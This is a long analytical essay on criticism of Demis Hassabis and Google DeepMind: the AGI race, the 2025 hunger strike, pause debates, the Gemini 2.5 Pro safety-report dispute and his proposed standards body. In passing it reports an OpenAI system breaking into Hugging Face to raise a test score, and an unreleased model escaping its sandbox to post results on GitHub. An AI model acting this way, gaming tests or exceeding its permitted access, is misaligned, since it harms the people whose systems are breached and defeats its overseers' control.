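# Critics of Demis Hassabis's AGI project: safety advocates, AI skeptics and his replies

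## Hassabis, DeepMind and his case for building AGI

Demis Hassabis is an AI researcher who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Safety advocates say that he is building something dangerous and moving too fast. Skeptics say that he exaggerates how close AGI is. Both criticisms could be true, though there is some tension between them because a distant AGI is also a distant danger. A company that exaggerates how close it is to a goal can push its rivals to hurry.

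### From DeepMind to Gemini

Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and a doctorate in neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, according to TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023). He had turned down a bigger offer from Facebook, partly because Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines. The founders also wanted Google's money to pay for researchers and computing power they could not otherwise afford.

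In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The board game has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many for any computer to check. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games, then had it play against itself millions of times to learn which few moves were worth examining.

AlphaFold applied the same idea to biology. A protein is a string of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the string. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades. DeepMind then ran it on roughly 200 million known proteins and released the results for free. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

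After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind, as ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* reported at the time. This changed his job from running a research lab to being responsible for a commercial product that competed directly with OpenAI's. That product was Gemini, the new lab's main one, a family of large language models (neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text). Gemini 3 briefly led the field in November 2025, but by August 2026 Google had fallen behind again, and its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates.

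### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the changes to staff in two memos, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. A Google spokesperson told Cai, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions. Hassabis now advises, so the company's actions since that date cannot simply be attributed to him.

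Responsibility before that date is harder to divide than the job titles suggest. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. But Hassabis was chief executive throughout and the lab's public voice, so it seems fair to hold him answerable for what the lab did in those years, including what he left to others.

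People disagree about why he moved. Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking gave a consistent account in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). They said that nobody pushed him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a tech executive and would rather be a scientist.

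Three DeepMind engineers gave Nolan a less favorable account, saying that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One of them said Google typically reorganizes underperforming projects. Google disputed this account and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Cai, who interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, tied the reshuffle to Google's effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the seven said that Kavukcuoglu had the backing of Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had been urging staff to move faster. Constantin (2026) adds in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* that Hassabis demanded and won more control after an image-generation fiasco in 2024, only two years before he gave up the post.

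These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In most of them, Hassabis was letting go of Gemini well before August, and he may have tired of the job while his employer also wanted someone else to do it. It is still unclear whether he could have kept it if he had wanted to. The sources who say he left by choice knew his thinking but may have wanted to protect him, while the engineers who saw a power shift were watching from lower in the company.

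### What he means by AGI

Hassabis gave his fullest recent definition of AGI in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google colleague, published in the journal *Daedalus*. He defined it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. He argues that nobody can be sure a machine is fully general unless it can do everything the brain can.

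Hassabis considers the brain "general" because it could learn almost anything, not because it is best at everything. He compares it to a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealized computer, which can run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. A real brain has limited time and memory, so it has to specialize to some degree.

He also proposes testing an AI system by training it on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Early in 2026, his answer for existing systems was "clearly no". Another test is whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go. AlphaGo only found new strategies for playing it. He would want several such feats before calling a system even a candidate for AGI, and then an exhaustive search for gaps in its abilities. One gap he saw at the time was inconsistency. A model could solve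 Mathematical Olympiad problems and then make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone worded the question slightly differently.

Other people in the industry define AGI less strictly. When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, suggested that technologists mean a system that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people, Hassabis liked the contrast. He complained that some people had weakened the term, sometimes to raise money. He also said that AI would probably soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, but that this would not satisfy him because he wanted a system that could pose questions as good as those.

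Such a strict definition makes it hard to accuse Hassabis of claiming AGI prematurely. It also makes his forecasts bolder than the same dates would be from someone with a looser definition. By October 2026, he had shortened his forecast to two or three years, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

### The argument for building it

In rough outline, Hassabis argues that people use intelligence to solve all their other problems, so a machine that has it would bring very large gains in medicine, energy and science. He considers the risks serious but thinks people can manage them if they have time and use the scientific method. He concludes that careful scientists should lead the work.

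When DeepMind was starting out in 2010, Hassabis took investors a business plan that read "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else", as he recalled in a Stanford talk published by McDowell (2026). He had been drawn to the big questions of physics since school, but decided that there were too many for one lifetime and that it made sense to build a tool that would help experts with all of them.

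Hassabis thinks the tool should work because, as he told Manyika, most things in nature have a stable structure that survived over time, and a neural network can probably learn that kind of structure. An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold learned enough of the pattern to search only a tiny fraction of them. Before taking on a problem, Hassabis looks for three things: a vast space of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator that can generate some) to learn the shape of that space, and a clear measure of success. He thinks a great many problems meet these criteria.

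AlphaFold is good evidence for this, but not for the whole plan. People chose the protein problem, gathered the data, and decided what would count as success. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and an AGI in his sense would have to do that, which AlphaFold can't. A safety advocate could also cite AlphaFold as a reason to build more specialized systems instead, since it delivered an enormous benefit with none of the dangers of a general, autonomous system. Hassabis's reply would have to rest on generality. AlphaFold only predicts molecular structures, but he said at Stanford that a learning system that is general enough could be applied to almost anything.

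He told Perrigo that AI might help cure "maybe all diseases" within about ten years. It might also bring fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. Energy would then cost almost nothing, desalination could end water shortages, and the result would be what he calls "radical abundance", in which people no longer have to fight over resources. He doubts that countries will act together quickly enough on climate change without new technology, and he compared AI to the cavalry. If he is right about the diseases, every year of delay will lead to deaths that AGI could have prevented, so his argument deserves an answer from anyone who wants to stop building it.

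Most of Hassabis's case for building AGI remains a prediction. Isomorphic Labs, which aims to turn AlphaFold's kind of biology into medicines, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. That October, sixteen years after DeepMind's founding, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported that the company planned to apply for its first clinical trial before the end of the year.

Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, told TIME that the world already has the technology to deal with climate change and redistribute wealth, and lacks only the political will. Hassabis has no developed answer to this objection. When Perrigo pressed him in 2025 on who would own the abundance, he said that he had not spent much time on the question but probably should, and that economists and philosophers needed to work on it. He argues much more convincingly that the gains would be large than that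 most people would share in them.

Hassabis describes two risks from AGI. The first is misuse, because a system that can find cures can also find toxins, and it is hard to give the technology to well-meaning people while keeping it from criminals and hostile states. The second is losing control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He declines to put a number on either risk. Leading researchers disagree sharply about how likely a loss of control is, and he takes this to mean that nobody yet knows enough to quantify it. He concludes that researchers should measure the danger and deal with it "ahead of time". A more cautious person could conclude from the same lack of knowledge that developers should wait to build AGI until the danger has been measured.

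By his own account, Hassabis thinks going ahead would be justified if developers worked scientifically and took their time. In the 2023 TIME interview he said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He compared some people in AI to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Perrigo, who conducted the interview, dates it to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the warning was not a reaction to losing the lead. In the *Daedalus* conversation three years later, he still contrasted the scientific method with a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions afterwards.

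Hassabis's argument requires unhurried conditions, but at Stanford in June 2026 he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs. If he is right, the labs do not have those conditions, and his own lab is one of the competitors. The charge that he is going too fast is strongest here because critics can make it without any premise he would reject.

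Hassabis's remaining claim is that careful scientists should lead. He calls himself "a scientist first and foremost", and his conduct partly supports this. He gave away AlphaFold's predictions when he could have sold them, and in 2022 DeepMind was holding back its chatbot, Sparrow, to add features such as citing sources. But competition was already working against this caution. Early that year DeepMind published Chinchilla, a study that showed how to get more capable models from the same computing power. DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing would help less scrupulous companies, and Hassabis told TIME that one reason for going ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true, but every lab can give the same reason for almost anything, and if they all accept it, having careful people in charge makes little difference.

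Careful people also need the power to say no. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Alphabet for a legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling its AI, but Alphabet ended the talks in 2021. Asked whether the independent ethics board rumoured to be part of the 2014 sale existed, Hassabis said that it was "all confidential". In 2014 he also obtained a pledge from Google that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its public commitment not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Hassabis denies that he compromised. He told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous, that democracies needed help to defend themselves, and that he still held to the principle that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. Even if he is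 right, the specific promises he obtained in 2014 did not last, and since August 2026 he has not had the final say over the lab he founded.

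## The 2025 hunger strike and the charge that DeepMind sped up AGI

In September 2025 two men went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They wanted Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, if the other leading developers stopped too. He does not appear to have made that promise, although his public position has moved toward the strikers'.

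### The strike and its demand

Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, began the London strike a few days after the activist Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, a rival AI company. Denys Sheremet joined Trazzi. On his fourth day, Trazzi said in technewsforg33ks' *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025) that he thought models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro were getting close to dangerous capabilities.

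Trazzi fasted for about six days. He stopped on Thursday 11 September because he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Sheremet was still fasting that Saturday, about a week in, when he and Reichstadter encouraged each other over a video call.

*Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reposted Trazzi's full statement, which urged everyone at DeepMind to do what they could to stop the race to AGI. The statement ended by asking Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop immediately, whereas Trazzi's request would not have required DeepMind to stop until its rivals agreed to.

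Particle News, in a digest of the press coverage, described the demand as a halt to new releases. This is a weaker request than a halt to development, because a company that stops releasing models can still train stronger ones in private. A halt to development would be harder for outsiders to check, however. Particle News also reported that DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

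In his own statement, Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed a 2023 letter saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This was a good argument because Sheremet was asking Hassabis only to act on a danger he had already acknowledged.

Mikhail Samin, who also works on AI risk, thought the strikes were a mistake. He argued online that the other labs would almost certainly not stop unless the US government told them to, so a promise from DeepMind would only communicate its position. He suggested pressing the labs to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. He also thought that a hunger strike works by making its target look like a villain. Trazzi replied that he was not casting Hassabis as a villain, and that the promise was reasonable to ask of someone who had said so much about safety. Another participant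 in the discussion liked the demand because DeepMind could agree to it without expecting ever to have to stop, and campaigners would gain a public victory.

Samin was right that the promise would not have stopped anyone by itself. Whether it would have been useless depends on why the labs keep going. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compare the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, every player would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A promise to stop if the others stop is then worth little, because a lab gains most from racing when its rivals have stopped.

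But a lab's leaders may believe that the race could kill everyone, including the winner. If so, they should prefer a joint halt even to winning, which makes the race a different game, called a stag hunt. Each player in a stag hunt will cooperate if confident that the others will, and public promises can add to that confidence. So the promise would have been most useful if Hassabis believed the risk was as serious as described in the letter he signed. Inspections would still have been needed to verify it, since labs cannot see each other's training runs.

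### From DeepMind to the race

The strikers accused DeepMind of taking part in a race. Hassabis also faces the more serious charge that his company helped start it. According to this argument, DeepMind made AGI a goal that investors would fund, Google bought DeepMind, and fear of what Google might do with AGI led Elon Musk and others to found OpenAI. OpenAI's ChatGPT then set off a commercial race, and Google responded with Gemini. These events all happened, but it is harder to show how much each one caused the next.

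Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind within four years of its founding as an AGI lab. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) treats the sale as a possible turning point in business history. The sale shows that very large companies would pay for a lab with that goal. But they may not have been paying for the goal, since neural networks already had ordinary commercial uses and few people could build them.

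There is better evidence that DeepMind helped prompt OpenAI's founding. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, reports that Musk took it badly when Larry Page, Google's co-founder, dismissed fears that machines would supplant people as "speciesist". Hassabis wanted to limit the danger by gathering the top researchers into one team, a sort of Manhattan Project. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. As Hassabis saw it, they then used that knowledge to double-cross him by backing a rival.

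This is Hassabis's own account, but it helps his critics. If it is accurate, the people behind OpenAI knew what DeepMind was planning and set up a competitor anyway, at least partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Hassabis's plan could prevent a race only if everyone else accepted a single project, and his belonged to Google.

DeepMind had much less to do with the step from OpenAI's founding to ChatGPT. Seven years passed between the two, and Google spent much of that time holding back, although it could have started a race over chatbots before November 2022 if it had wanted one. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Google had invented the key technologies behind modern AI, but ChatGPT still took it by surprise. Fortune (2026) describes a leaked memo, probably by the Google researcher Noam Shazeer, complaining that the company was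 too bureaucratic and afraid of risk to succeed against nimbler rivals.

Google did speed up its rivals in another way, by publishing its research. Hassabis told Axios in February 2025 that the company had published almost all of its innovations, including AlphaGo and the transformer, the neural-network design behind both ChatGPT and Gemini. "Clearly that makes progress go faster," he said. He was defending open science, but a safety advocate could quote him as admitting that Google sped up AI progress. DeepMind would bear only part of the responsibility, since Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer.

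Gemini is the part of the story for which Hassabis is most clearly responsible, because he ran the lab that built it and did so willingly. Gemini's progress also pushed OpenAI to declare a "code red" three years after Google had declared one over ChatGPT.

Without DeepMind, Google would still have had its other AI lab, Google Brain, whose researchers would probably still have invented the transformer. Chips would have kept improving, and somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually. But OpenAI might have started later and with less urgency, or not at all. DeepMind probably brought the race forward, though nobody can say by how much. Even a small speed-up matters on Hassabis's own view. He told an audience at Davos, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, that making AI technically safe is "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space".

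The charge that Hassabis helped to sustain the race is much stronger than the charge that he started it. Musk, Sam Altman and their backers made their own decisions, some of which Hassabis opposed, but he himself decided to compete.

### How Hassabis answers

Hassabis agrees that the race is bad. He has said he would have kept AI in the lab for longer. He also wanted the last steps toward AGI to take place at an organization like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and govern together. A shared project would remove the reason to hurry, because its members would pool their researchers and share the results. It might also have eased the fear that led to OpenAI's founding, since no single company would own it.

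Governments gave up little by sharing CERN's colliders, which make nothing that a company could sell or an army would want, but they would give up a great deal by sharing AGI. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists the CERN idea among a series of failed attempts to govern AI. At Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, said such an organization was "a million years from where we are".

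Meanwhile Hassabis kept competing. In that same Davos session he said he had always been confident of getting back to the top of the leaderboards, and that this had meant restoring a "startup mentality" across the organization. Google was getting used to shipping its models "more and more quickly". Later in the conversation he wished for a slower pace. He could sincerely want cooperation and still compete because it is lacking. But wishing for a slower pace is easy when it requires no sacrifice, and he did not take the easy way to act on that wish that the strikers offered him.

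Hassabis also argues that if one lab stopped, the others would continue. He made this argument at length about the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he refused to sign. He said that only the signatories would have stopped, and that a pause needed the whole world to take part, including China, and somebody to monitor it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, did not sign either. He wanted governments to ban frontier development outright.

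Hassabis went further and argued that a long pause could make things worse. If everyone stopped developing AI for ten years while chips and data centers kept improving, a talented programmer at home might end up with as much computing power as a whole data center has now. The race would then be among countless strangers instead of a few developers who know each other.

This is a serious objection to a long pause that doesn't limit chips, but a much weaker one to a pause that is short or does limit them. It also doesn't account for what safety researchers would learn during the pause, and Hassabis himself says time is what they need most. The point about stopping alone doesn't answer Trazzi, who never asked DeepMind to stop alone. Hassabis could have said that he would stop if the others did and that he expected them to refuse.

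His third answer is that the benefits justify the work. He usually points to AlphaFold, which more than 3 million researchers now use, according to Fortune (2026). He believes the same approach could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient".

But AlphaFold is a narrow system. A halt to frontier models would not have affected it or most of the drug research that Isomorphic Labs is building on it. Hassabis thinks the industry does too little of this kind of work, and he said at Davos that there should be "a lot more examples" of it. Someone could agree with him and conclude that DeepMind should build more systems like AlphaFold and stop pursuing AGI.

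To justify AGI, Hassabis needs benefits that narrow systems cannot deliver. The best candidate is asking new scientific questions, which AlphaFold cannot do. A general system might also help in fields that lack the large, clean datasets that AlphaFold learned from. Both are possible, but AlphaFold's success is not evidence for either. Hassabis also conceded at Davos that predictions in the natural sciences often need experimental testing, which takes time however clever the system is.

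People could also keep using existing models during a pause. Hassabis said even the developers were too busy building to explore everything those models could do. Some of the benefits he promises are therefore available without the next model, and a pause would delay fewer of them than the number of years lost would suggest.

### What he has said about a pause

Before the strike, Hassabis objected to pausing partly because of the timing. Asked in 2025 whether he would stop, he told WIRED that he did not think existing systems posed "any sort of existential risk". Windows Central repeated the remark in *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*. Someone with this view could still promise to stop later, under stated conditions.

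In January 2026, four months after the strike, Hassabis went further. On a Davos panel with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" so that society could get AGI right, but that this "would require some coordination". Transformer reported that when someone asked him on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered, "I think so."

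Hassabis's answer was close to what Trazzi wanted, and it would be unfair to call it an evasion. But he agreed to advocate a pause, not to commit DeepMind to one. His condition was also much harder to meet. Trazzi had asked for the agreement of the other major AI companies, while the question at Davos assumed that every company and every country would agree, so a single refusal would release him. He did not say what would count as a pause, how long it should last or who would check it. There is no evidence that the strike influenced his answer, though Trazzi says that some DeepMind employees supported the strike internally.

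Over the following months the idea became much less unusual. On 11 July 2026 hundreds of people marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a banner reading "Stop the AI race" (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). Three days later Hassabis published an essay proposing a US watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Later that month employees of several labs signed a statement on "pacing" AI. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but were not yet asking any company to slow down.

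OpenAI did briefly pause its model training by itself. Altman said the company was forced to do so after one of its systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. A short pause after an accident is much easier than an open-ended one, but it shows that some pauses are possible despite competition.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis backed him, writing that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Amodei wanted coordination among democratic countries, without China. If Hassabis accepted that part of the plan, he had dropped the most demanding condition in the Davos question and moved closer to Trazzi's position.

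Even so, Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) found that no leading company was willing to slow down alone. The only concrete measure Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted was letting independent observers inside to check their safety work. Google did not immediately say whether it was discussing a slowdown with its rivals.

Hassabis's warnings have since become more urgent. In Dublin on 14 October, he called the year's hacking incidents involving AI "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could come within a year or two, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He asked companies and governments to work harder on security, but the article includes no promise to pause. By then he expected AGI in two or three years, whereas at Davos he had wanted development to go more slowly than his own forecast of five to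 ten years.

As of early December 2026, neither Hassabis nor Google appears to have made the commitment Trazzi asked for. Hassabis could still call for it, but he stepped down as chief executive in August and can no longer make it on DeepMind's behalf. Sundar Pichai or Koray Kavukcuoglu would have to do that.

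## The Gemini 2.5 Pro release, the 2026 standards body and voluntary safety rules

Trazzi wanted a new promise from DeepMind. Google's record on its several earlier public safety promises is the best guide to whether DeepMind would keep another. The clearest test of those promises was Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would begin with voluntary rules and later make them compulsory, which suggests that he doesn't think promises are enough either.

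### What Google promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that Google and 15 other companies had agreed to voluntary promises about risk. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Under paragraph I, the companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They "should also consider" outside evaluations, such as tests by independent experts or their home governments, "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, they would explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks. They also promised to report publicly what their models could and could not do.

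Google had made similar promises before, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). In July 2023 the company told the White House it would publish a report, with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. That October it accepted a G7 code of conduct that included a reporting rule.

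None of these promises had legal force, and there were early reasons to doubt them. Four major developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not given it that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

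### The missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it to all free users within days. It did not publish a model card, which describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no report yet because the release was "experimental". Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested the model. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini.

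The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, says in its briefing *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the card did not mention any external testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. The tests had found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though not yet dangerous ones. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) notes that a longer report appeared in late June.

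On 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis from 60 UK parliamentarians of many parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which governments and outside experts had tested each model, and when.

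A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. But Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, a British government body, only after the model's public release.

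### Whether Google broke its word

The literal wording of the Seoul text is more favorable to Google than the letter was. It sets no deadline for publishing a report, so a late one still counts. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment, and Google says it carried one out. The text also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, so nothing clearly obliged it to give the British institute early access.

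Google's conduct is harder to defend under paragraph VIII. For five months the company did not say publicly whether any government had tested the model, even when reporters asked, and it answered only after the parliamentarians had complained. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. The charge seems fair because Google did not explain its outside testing when asked directly, though it could reply that paragraph VIII calls for a general account of how it works with outsiders, with no deadline and no list for each model.

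Calling the release "experimental" is a poor excuse. If a label could suspend the promises, a company could avoid them by never describing a model as finished. The label also meant little here, since PauseAI describes the "preview" version that came with a model card in April as essentially the same model.

The promises were supposed to let outsiders judge a model's risks in time to act on them. Google did not make that possible, but it followed the wording closely enough to say it had complied. The wording was partly at fault, and it did little to constrain other signatories either. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by the time of the letter xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby.

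Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, doubted that the letter addressed the right problem. He thought that most of the risk comes from models companies use internally, so public release is a bad time to share what a model can do. He also ranked Google among the top three AI companies for publishing test results, far ahead of Meta and xAI. After another participant in the discussion showed him PauseAI's evidence, he agreed that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but said that perhaps he just didn't care much about them.

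Later events support his view of where the danger lies. In July 2026 OpenAI described a test of an unreleased model in a closed environment without general internet access. The model had received conflicting instructions, one of which was to post its results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the environment, broke out and posted the results. Because this happened before release, a model card published on release day would not have helped.

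But the broken promise still did harm, because it gave the public less reason to trust Google on promises it cannot check. Anybody can compare the date of a model's release with the date of its safety report. Under paragraph I, the companies also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during training where appropriate, but outsiders cannot see how a company handles a model internally.

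### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokers. The brokers fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

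AI companies would likewise provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download their models. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form the majority.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks to decide which models to cover. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from. Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would raise or replace the benchmarks as AI improved. It would encourage companies with frontier models to publish model cards, protect themselves against hackers, vet important staff and pay for enough safety research.

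These companies would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". The reviewers would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them.

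Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government could make them compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. This would provide an organization to run the conditional pause that the hunger strikers wanted. Hassabis did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or on what evidence.

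The compulsory version of the plan would have prevented much of the trouble over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google could not have released the model in the United States until outsiders had tested it. The voluntary stage would have changed much less, because Google could have skipped the review or, since "up to 30 days" is a maximum, submitted the model a day before release. Even for the later stage, Hassabis wrote only of encouraging model cards rather than requiring them.

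Stein-Perlman's concern applies to both stages. A company has to submit a model only when it wants to release it, so it could keep using a dangerous one internally without review. Only the power to coordinate a slowdown would cover internal use.

### The objections

The plan won support from people who agree on little else. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its endorsers, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Some of this support may therefore be for the voluntary stage, and could fade when the tests are due to become compulsory.

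Bengio saw the same weakness. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis's essay partly addresses these concerns. It makes compulsory tests the goal and mentions outside auditors who would help with assessments, but it gives no date for making the tests compulsory and does not say who would judge whether they were good enough.

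*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece by three former officials and policy experts, notes that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models quickly outgrow benchmarks, and developers can change a model after it has passed its tests. If compulsory review has to wait until everyone agrees that the tests are robust, a company that dislikes it can always find a reason for further delay.

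Other critics worry about funding, and they can point to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low. Some large brokers find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

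Hassabis's answer is a board with more independent members than industry ones. FINRA's board already has more public governors than industry representatives, yet FINRA still attracts these complaints. The Council on Foreign Relations experts see a closer parallel in the credit-rating agencies, which rated investments for the companies selling them and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define what "safe" means. This seems better than Hassabis's answer, though somebody else would then have to pay those people.

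The experts also want guaranteed access to models. Developers now decide for each release whether to give testers access under a confidentiality agreement, much as Google did with the UK institute. Hassabis would let developers keep this choice until the compulsory stage. But the body would then hold unreleased models from every leading lab, which would make it a prime target for spies. He does not discuss this risk in his essay.

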